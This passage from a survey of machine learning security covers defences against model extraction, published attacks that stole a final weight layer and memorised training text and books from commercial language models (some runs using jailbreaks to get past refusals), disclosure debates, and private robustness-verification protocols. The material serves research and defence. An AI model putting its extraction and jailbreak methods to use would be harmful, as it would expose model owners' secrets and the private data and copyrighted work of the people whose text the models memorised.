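A service can round its scores to make the network's weights harder to recover. Rounding to three decimal places degrades an attacker's slope estimates about as much as 16-bit arithmetic does, and few customers would notice. Returning only labels raises the number of queries needed from millions to billions, according to published figures, but it also removes confidence scores that customers may need. A hospital, for example, might want to send every low-confidence scan to a doctor. Neither measure prevents an attacker from training a substitute network on the labels.

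Rounding the inputs may be more effective against exact extraction. The published attacks assume that the attacker can submit any numbers, and locating a bend precisely requires extremely small steps. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, would rule out most of those steps without affecting customers who send only photographs.

**Query limits.** If each account were limited to a million queries a day, one account would need more than 14 years to collect 5.3 billion answers. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would need less than a week, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. Tighter limits would inconvenience legitimate customers with a lot of data to process. They would also do little to stop an attacker from building a rough substitute for the network, which takes far fewer queries.

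**Detection.** Many of the queries in an exact extraction attack are random noise, and others form long series of nearly identical inputs along the decision boundary. A provider could look for these unusual patterns, but an attacker might hide them by spreading the queries over many accounts or mixing them with ordinary ones. To catch that, the provider would have to keep customers' inputs and compare them across accounts, which would create a new store of patient data if the inputs are medical scans.

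## Leaks found in deployed systems

Exact extraction attacks have so far worked only on small networks, mostly ones the researchers trained themselves. Researchers have also obtained one layer of weights and large amounts of training text from commercial language models, in some cases for a few dollars.

### One layer of weights

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a raw score, called a logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

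z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of internal numbers, and W is an l × h table of weights. The model then converts the logits z into probabilities.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final weight matrix W from commercial models. W converts a model's hidden state, a list of h numbers, into l logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The attack works because h is much smaller than l. If a model has five tokens and h = 2, for example, every list of five logits is a weighted sum of the two columns of W, so any third list can be computed from two that are not multiples of each other. With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until each new list of logits can be computed from the earlier ones. The number of lists needed is h, and the same lists determine W up to multiplication by an unknown h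 × h matrix.

The services didn't return logits directly. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. The attacker could raise four tokens by a known amount B, enough to bring them into the top five, and compare each with the model's usual first choice, R. If y is the log-probability that the service returns, then

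z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

and each query gives four logits relative to R.

| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of h were correct. In LLaMA 7B, an open model that Carlini and colleagues used for testing, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 = 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. By comparison, the larger network in the 2026 label-only attack had 14,090 parameters.

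The attack can't extract a whole large model exactly, because it depends on the last layer being linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although the hidden dimension h gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret.

Both companies changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Letting customers use either log-probabilities or logit adjustments, but not both in one query, makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. An attacker can still find the logits from adjustments alone by measuring how much each token's logit must be raised to make that token the first choice. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the major models no longer accept the specific queries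 the attack used.

### Training text from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) obtained training data from gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They first tried an older extraction method, but only 0.02% of the resulting tokens belonged to passages copied from known web text. They then found a kind of request that made the model drop its chatbot style and emit training text about 150 times as often. For $200 they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

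OpenAI had not published its training set, so the researchers needed another way to tell memorised text from invented text. They combined four public collections of mostly web text, 9 terabytes in all, and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) appeared there word for word. They chose that threshold after checking news articles written after one of the largest collections was compiled and finding no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. They also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, while the automatic check found 70, so the count of 10,000 is probably too low.

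Of the outputs tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers. A detail counted only if it also appeared in the public collections, so every confirmed leak was of something already online, which limits what the figure shows about harm. The check would also have missed any private records the model had memorised.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already produced, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. The conversational training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, much as MemGuard hid membership information from attacks that use scores.

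### Books from newer models

The ChatGPT attack did not work on any other commercial model the group tested, but researchers have since found other methods. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment that Javi Rando and Florian Tramèr reported in 2024. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data, and ChatGPT then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

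In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave the models a short opening passage from a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Two complied directly, while the other two needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The costs exclude jailbreaking.

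| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These percentages count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and the attack failed at the first step. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure doesn't show how much of the book it had memorised. The settings also differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

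Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised. All four models are now old, but later models also memorised data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI retracted the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

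Famous books are an extreme case because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how repetition affects leakage in open models whose training data is known. Given the start of a passage, a model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts if the passage occurred once in the training data, and in 48.5% if it occurred ten or more times. The second figure comes from only 26 prompts, but the difference is very large. A patient's record that appears once is therefore much less likely to leak than a bestseller, though it still can.

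*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, is probably wrong to report that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper points out that its measure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage, and that each prompt contained a detailed summary of the passage. A capable model could produce many such matches without having seen the book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports 20–51% coverage but no matching passage longer than 20 words.

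Cooper co-wrote the rival study with Ahmed, but these objections don't depend on who makes them. Some of the fine-tuned models did produce long exact passages, up to about 460 words, which is good evidence of memorisation. Finding out how much of the 85–90% is also memorised would require running the same procedure on books the models had never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) turns this into a general rule that a passage counts as extracted only if the model is more likely to produce it than comparable text from outside the training data.

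### Laboratory attacks without a field test

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of commercial language models. Researchers had demonstrated weight extraction and training-data extraction on services in public use, but none of the representative studies of membership inference had tested one. One large evaluation in the review found that membership inference on a language model's original training data was barely better than guessing. The high success rates of membership inference against small image classifiers therefore may not hold for commercial language models.

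Some leaks come from how a provider handles prompts, not from what the model learned. Providers often save the work done on a recent prompt so that they can answer faster if the same text arrives again. An audit of 17 providers in late 2024 found this at eight of them, seven of which shared the saved work between customers. A customer can then infer from a fast reply that another customer recently sent the same text. Training with DP-SGD would not help, because it protects the training data, not customers' prompts.

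### Whether to publish an attack

All three groups warned the companies before publishing. Nasr's group discovered its attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days. Carlini's group got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights, deleted the data afterwards, and published once the affected companies had defences in place. Ahmed's group notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and also waited 90 days.

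The main argument for publishing is that withholding a simple attack doesn't keep it secret. In early August 2023, before Nasr's group had told OpenAI about its attack, several other people found the same trick, though they didn't realise that the output was training data. Another group independently discovered the weakness that Carlini's group used. Malicious attackers could have found either one. Publication also warns customers and smaller providers who would not otherwise hear of the weakness.

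*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to study attacks that do little damage today. From a security perspective, a broken protection is itself a failure, and studying it early prepares developers for more powerful models. Publishing attacks can also help people whose work is in the training data by giving them evidence that a model can reproduce it. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two US copyright cases, the judges said the writers who sued had not shown convincingly that the models could reproduce their books.

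The argument against publishing these attacks is that other people can copy them cheaply. Warning the companies first reduces this risk only if they can fix the problem in time. When the 90 days ended on 9 December 2025, the book attack still worked on some of the systems, and Ahmed's group published the following month. OpenAI and Google could block the weight attack by changing an interface, but text that a model has memorised stays in its weights. Filters and refusals only make the text harder to extract, and a new jailbreak may defeat them.

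These cases are stronger evidence for private disclosure than for publication. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before Carlini's paper appeared, so its publication did not prompt the changes, though knowing that it was coming may have helped. Researchers can also publish without releasing everything. Carlini's group withheld the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models and never extracted the models' last layers, and Ahmed's group released full outputs only for books in the public domain.

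Outsiders often can't tell whether a fix works. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers had tested defences on services in public use less than half as often as they had tested attacks.

### What practitioners worry about

Published warnings help only if the people who build and run models hear about them and take them seriously. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning. They chose the 12 from 24 people who replied to posters at a 2023 Women in Cybersecurity conference or through their university's alumni message board.

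The participants rated their concern about confidentiality, integrity and availability in machine learning, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered confidentiality and integrity more important than availability. When asked about six kinds of threat, they were most concerned about information disclosure and data tampering. Five of the 12 had come across a security vulnerability in a machine learning project, and one participant described "indirect access to information of private nature".

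Of the eight participants with neural network experience, five said that poisoning of the training data best described the threat to such networks, two chose altered inputs, and only one chose reverse-engineering the model to extract information. Seven of all 12 participants actively followed security news, most often through social media, so practitioners may see a post about a published attack before they see the paper.

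The survey shows that some professionals hold these views, but not how common the views are. People who respond to a poster about machine learning security probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and many of the participants had ties to one university. Even if the sample had been random, finding that five out of 12 participants had encountered a vulnerability would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 15% to 72% among all practitioners.

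Kakkad and colleagues also conclude that people with a privacy education are more concerned about attacks on machine learning. Their data doesn't support this. One of the five participants with a privacy education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the seven without one. Kakkad and colleagues report a value of 0.001 for this comparison and treat it as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.73.

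The academic half of the study was 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, all volunteers with an interest in security. They tried two hacking exercises and answered questions about whether such exercises are a good way to learn. None of the questions covered confidentiality or privacy, so the study can't show whether industry and academia differ in how seriously they take leaks.

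## Verifying robustness without revealing the model or the data

A company that lets an auditor run an ordinary verifier has to hand over the model's weights. With cryptography, the company can instead run the verifier itself and prove that it did so correctly, or run it jointly with the auditor on data that neither of them can read.

To prove robustness, the company first publishes a commitment to the weights, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the company from later claiming that it committed to different ones. The company then gives a zero-knowledge proof of a statement about the committed network, such as "this network gives the same label to every input within 0.1 of this image". A true statement always passes the auditor's check, and a false one has almost no chance of passing.

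Such proofs take a lot of computing power, and the amount grows with the complexity of the computation being proved. Two systems from 2026, PANDA and SecureCROWN, therefore use CROWN, a fairly simple verifier that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

CROWN works out a range of possible values for each neuron, starting with the first layer. Suppose the input z to a ReLU neuron can be anywhere between −1 and 3. The neuron's output is 0 until z reaches 0 and then rises to 3. The straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3) never falls below this output, so

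max(0, z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

The line is least accurate at z = 0, where it gives 0.75 and the neuron outputs 0. CROWN can use either 0 or z as a line that never rises above the output. It uses z here because the range extends further above zero than below. If the whole range is positive, the neuron is always on and both lines are z. If the whole range is negative, both are 0.

A small network shows how the lines combine. Let s = x₁ + x₂, and let two hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, s) and h₂ = max(0, s + 2). The correct label's score exceeds the other label's by h₂ − h₁. At the input (0.5, 0.5), if each coordinate can change by up to 1, s lies between −1 and 3. The second neuron's input lies between 1 and 5, so it is always on and h₂ = s + 2. Replacing h₁ with its upper line gives

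h₂ − h₁ ≥ (s + 2) − 0.75(s + 1) = 0.25s + 1.25

The right-hand side is smallest at s = −1, where it equals 1. The correct label therefore always scores highest, and the network is robust at this input. A method that tracked only ranges could not prove this. It would find that h₂ is at least 1 and h₁ is at most 3, so it could conclude only that the difference is at least −2.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs are left. For a lower bound, it uses the upper line for every neuron with a negative coefficient, as with h₁, and the lower line for the rest. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer, while Reluplex can take exponential time. But CROWN's bounds can be too loose to certify a network that is robust, so a failure to certify doesn't show that an adversarial example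 exists.

### What a neuron's case gives away

A ReLU neuron is always on, always off or able to switch, and a proof that named the case for each neuron would be easy to check. But it would leak information about the weights. Suppose the company announces that a first-layer neuron can switch when each coordinate of (0.5, 0.5) changes by up to 1. If the neuron has weights w₁ and w₂ and constant term b, its input starts at 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ + b, and the changes can move it by at most |w₁| + |w₂|. The announcement therefore means that

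|0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ + b| < |w₁| + |w₂|

This rules out some weights and shows that the neuron's crease, where it switches on or off, passes within a distance of 1 from the input. An auditor could locate the crease by repeating the question with other radii and inputs. Weight-extraction attacks need that location.

Zhong and colleagues raise this problem for sigmoid and tanh neurons, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, but the same reasoning applies to ReLUs. They designed PANDA to leave each neuron's case out of its proofs.

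### Proving each step of CROWN

In PANDA (August 2026), the company and the auditor first agree on an input, a radius and the network's architecture. The company rounds the weights to whole numbers, because the proof system can't handle fractions, and runs CROWN privately. The company then commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, and proves that each result follows from the earlier ones and that the final bound is good enough.

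For sigmoid and tanh neurons, CROWN has to search for suitable lines. Checking a line takes much less computation than finding one, so the company does the search outside the proof and proves only that the lines are valid.

For a ReLU neuron, the company proves that the upper line meets the neuron's output at both ends of the range. In the example, 0.75(z + 1) matches the neuron's outputs of 0 at z = −1 and 3 at z = 3. Since the graph of a ReLU only bends upwards, a line joining two points on it can't fall below it between them. For the lower line, az, the company proves that a(a − 1) = 0, so a must be 0 or 1. These checks are the same for neurons that are always on or always off, so they don't reveal which case applies.

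Testing four points is enough to check that a line bounds an S-shaped curve. The gap between line and curve must be smallest either at one end of the input range or where the two have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, one on each side of zero. For example, suppose the input to a tanh neuron lies between −1.5 and 0.2, and the upper line joins the ends of the curve over that range. The line's slope is about 0.65, and the curve has that slope at −0.68 and 0.68.

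At −0.68, the line is at −0.37 and the curve at −0.59, so the line is above the curve, as it should be. At 0.68, the line is at 0.51 and the curve at 0.59. The line is too low there, but this doesn't matter because 0.68 is outside the range. If the company said so, however, it would disclose something about the range, which depends on the private weights. It instead proves that

(u − z₂) · (line at z₂ − curve at z₂) ≥ 0

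where u is the top of the range and z₂ is the positive point with matching slope. If z₂ is inside the range, u − z₂ is positive, so the line can't be below the curve. Here, both factors are negative (−0.48 and −0.08) and their product is about 0.04. The auditor learns only that the product is not negative. Zhong and colleagues prove that any line that passes all four checks is valid over the whole range, and that CROWN's lines always pass.

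The table shows average results for their largest networks, which classify handwritten digits and have 2.9 million parameters. Each proof ran on one processor core.

| Type of neuron | Proving | Verifying | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| Sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |
| Tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

Proving takes roughly 500 to 700 times as long as running CROWN, and verifying takes 20 to 30 times as long. That is slow but practical for an occasional audit.

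### What PANDA does not yet guarantee

The code behind these timings doesn't protect the weights. For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues built it from versions of the cryptographic components that lack the zero-knowledge property, and they warn against using it on confidential models. They estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would increase proving time by only a small constant factor.

Rounding is a more serious problem. PANDA proves that the rounded calculation satisfies CROWN's rules, but rounding errors could make a bound look slightly better than it is. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that a certificate guarantees robustness, even for the rounded version of the network. In their tests on the largest networks, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by an average of up to 6.3%.

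The researchers tested PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA certified all of them. The test could therefore show whether PANDA failed to certify valid claims, but not whether it certified false ones, which would be more dangerous.

Azkaban, developed at about the same time, handles rounding more rigorously. According to Zhong and colleagues, it produces zero-knowledge proofs for a different verifier, DeepZono, and tracks rounding errors so that its certificates are provably valid. They say that PANDA is faster and its proofs are much smaller. Azkaban may still be the better choice for a safety-critical product because it accounts for rounding errors.

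PANDA also reveals the number and size of the layers, though a company could disguise them by adding dummy layers and weights. A commitment helps customers only if the company then uses the network it committed to. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) reduces the computation needed to prove that a given prediction came from a network with particular hidden weights. A company could attach such a proof to each prediction, but this would still take considerable computation.

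### Computing on split secrets

PANDA requires both the company and the auditor to know the input, so it can't be used when a hospital wants to keep a patient's scan confidential. SecureCROWN, which Song and colleagues published in July 2026, runs CROWN as a secure two-party computation and hides both the weights and the input.

Each party splits its numbers into two shares, keeps one and sends the other. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, the company could split a weight of 7 into 52 and 55, whose sum, 107, reduces to 7. Either share alone is a random number and reveals nothing about the weight. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its shares of them.

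Multiplication requires a trusted dealer. Before the computation starts, the dealer picks random numbers a and b and gives each party shares of a, b and ab. To multiply x = 7 by y = 5 when a = 3 and b = 9, the parties reveal x − a = 4 and y − b = −4 to each other. They then use the identity

xy = ab + (y − b)a + (x − a)b + (x − a)(y − b)

which gives 27 − 12 + 36 − 16 = 35. Each party can compute a share of this result from the shares it already has. Neither knows a or b, so the revealed differences say nothing about x or y.

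The parties also need to choose lines for each neuron without learning which case it is in. SecureCROWN uses a single formula for the slope. If the neuron's input ranges from l to u,

slope = max(0, u) / (max(0, u) + max(0, −l) + 0.0001)

For the range from −1 to 3, this gives 3/4.0001, or about 0.75. It gives about 1 for the range from 1 to 5, and 0 for the range from −4 to −2. The parties carry out the same steps for every neuron, whichever case applies. SecureCROWN uses this slope for both lines, so the lower line for the first range is 0.75z, while PANDA would use z.

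The added 0.0001 prevents division by zero but makes the upper line slightly wrong. For the neuron that is always on, the line ends at 4.9999 when the true output is 5. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the verdict when the final bound is very close to zero, and leave a fix for future work.

In tests on eight networks, SecureCROWN always reached the same verdict as ordinary CROWN. CROWN could not certify many of the tested inputs, so these tests are better evidence against false certificates than PANDA's. A check took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. The slowest check was for a ten-layer photograph classifier with just under a million parameters. The parties exchanged 604 MB for that check, after the dealer had spent 71 seconds generating about 31 GB of random data. The dealer must generate new random data for each check.

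The dealer must not collude with either party. In the multiplication example, a party that learned a = 3 could add it to the revealed difference of 4 and get x = 7. Song and colleagues suggest replacing the dealer with trusted hardware or with another two-party protocol.

Their security proof also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. To estimate the effect of dropping this assumption, the researchers ran the same verification in a general-purpose toolkit, where protection against cheating increased the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the data exchanged from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN checks the same network in 4.3 seconds with 113 MB, so a specialised version with this protection would probably be much faster than the toolkit and exchange much less data. That version would still need something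 like PANDA's commitment to stop a company from entering a more robust network than the one it sells.

### Competing claims to be first

Song and colleagues describe SecureCROWN as the first privacy-preserving framework for verifying the robustness of neural networks. But *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) had already produced robustness certificates without revealing the model's weights, as part of a system for proving fairness.

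FairProof might give a loan applicant a certificate that the bank's model would have made the same decision if the applicant's gender were different, even if other details changed by up to a certain distance. To compute that distance, the bank sets gender to each possible value in turn and finds a lower bound on the pointwise robustness over the remaining details. The bank reports the smallest of these bounds on the certificate, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it was computed correctly.

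The search starts in the linear region that contains the applicant's record and spreads to neighbouring regions until it reaches the decision boundary. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so FairProof works only for tiny networks, and those in its experiments had at most ten hidden neurons. Yadav and colleagues point out that the proof also reveals how many borders between regions the search crossed.

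When Zhong and colleagues tried FairProof on their smallest digit classifier, four of five proofs ran for more than an hour without finishing and the fifth ran out of memory. They had to rewrite part of FairProof because that code was not public. On a network small enough for both systems, PANDA took 35 seconds to produce a proof and FairProof took 66, but FairProof's proof was smaller (19 KB compared with 4 MB) and quicker to verify.

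| System | Meant to hide | Largest network tested | Time for that network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Weights | 10 hidden neurons | About a minute | Tens of kilobytes |
| PANDA | Weights | 2.9 million parameters | 4–6 minutes, plus 10–14 seconds to verify | 17–32 MB |
| SecureCROWN | Weights and input | Just under 1 million parameters | 2.5–3.3 minutes, plus preparation | 604 MB |

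*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025), a thesis at Emory University, built on FairProof and dealt specifically with robustness. SecureCROWN appears to be the first system to verify robustness while hiding both the weights and the input, but Han's thesis means it was not the first to do so while hiding the weights. Zhong and colleagues overlook the thesis when they call FairProof the only earlier zero-knowledge system that can certify robustness at an input. Their main claim, that PANDA was the first private system to support sigmoid and tanh neurons, is narrower. FairProof and SecureCROWN don't contradict it, because both support only ReLUs.

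### What many answers could reveal

These systems protect the computation but not its results. SecureCROWN gives the data owner an exact lower bound on the gap between two labels' scores, and three such bounds were enough to recover the small linear classifier in the earlier example. The risks described below for neural networks are inferences from how the systems work, and neither Song's group nor Zhong's group reports testing them.

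With SecureCROWN, the data owner chooses the radius. If it is almost zero, each neuron's range shrinks to nearly a single point, and the bound is almost exactly the difference between the two scores at that input. A data owner could use this for the extraction attacks that need scores. The 2020 attack on a network with 100,000 parameters took about three million queries, which would take five weeks at one second per check. Rounding would make the attack harder, because SecureCROWN's numbers have a resolution of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, much closer to 32-bit than to 64-bit precision.

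The score difference would also help with membership inference, since it measures how confident the network is about a record. Training the network with DP-SGD would limit this leakage, but hiding the weights would not.

The model's owner would find these attacks hard to notice because SecureCROWN hides the input, the radius and the chosen labels, whereas an ordinary online service can look for suspicious series of inputs. The model's owner could limit the number of checks. The protocol could also reveal only whether the bound is positive, which would put the data owner in roughly the hard-label setting, where extraction takes far more queries.

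PANDA gives only a verdict, but the statement to be proved can include any threshold for the bound, so an auditor free to choose thresholds could find the bound by binary search. The auditor could treat a company's failure to produce a proof as a negative answer. But the company sees every question and can refuse a suspicious series. Speed is another obstacle, since a million proofs for the largest ReLU network would take one processor core about seven years.

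FairProof gives each customer a distance, and customers could pool theirs to learn more about the decision boundary.

### Passing an audit with a bad model

A valid proof can still mislead if the company knows the test data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can design its training data so that the resulting model passes a zero-knowledge audit but performs badly on new data from the same source. One model in the paper was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on fresh samples. The cryptography worked as intended, because the model had the certified accuracy on the audit data.

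They examined nine published audit schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable, including one that certifies differentially private training. Three of the six were vulnerable only if the auditor used public test data, as their authors had suggested. FairProof was among the schemes they considered resilient. It certifies each customer's own record, so the company has no fixed test set to prepare for.

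The same trick should work on robustness audits, though Luck and colleagues did not study them. An auditor might certify that a network is robust on 95 of 100 test images. In the 2019 membership experiments, one adversarially trained network was about twice as robust on its training images as on its test images. A company that had trained its network on the auditor's images could gain a similar advantage.

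To prevent this, the company should commit to its weights before the auditor draws fresh test data. The auditor can't safely reuse data that the company has seen, so each PANDA audit would need new inputs. SecureCROWN never shows the inputs to the company, so an auditor could in principle reuse them.

### Trusted hardware and supervised access

Confidential computing could protect the weights and the input with much less computation. It uses processors that run programs in protected memory, which even the operating system can't read. The company and the hospital could each send encrypted data to such a processor, which would run an ordinary verifier and release only the verdict. They could use any verifier that fits in the protected memory, including exact verifiers and those for convolutional networks, without converting its calculations into whole-number proofs.

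Mo and colleagues report that the main chip makers already build these processors and the large cloud companies rent them out, but that the processors still have limited resources for machine learning. The parties also have to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory by measuring how long operations take or observing which addresses a program uses. A mathematical proof of robustness would not depend on the hardware in this way, though a company would still need a secure computer to produce one.

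A company could also let an auditor work with the weights under supervision, for example on company computers that block file copying and under a contract that forbids disclosure. The auditor could then run any verifier and look for problems that a robustness certificate doesn't cover. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping weights private can hinder other inspections.

Supervised access requires an auditor whom both the company and its customers trust, and such an auditor may not exist. Yadav and colleagues list leaks of model details among the problems with third-party audits. Supervised access is still probably the most practical choice for a regulator that certifies a few products a year, because PANDA and SecureCROWN have so far worked only on fully connected networks much smaller than most commercial models. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful to a company with thousands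 of customers, who could all check the same proof without trusting an auditor.
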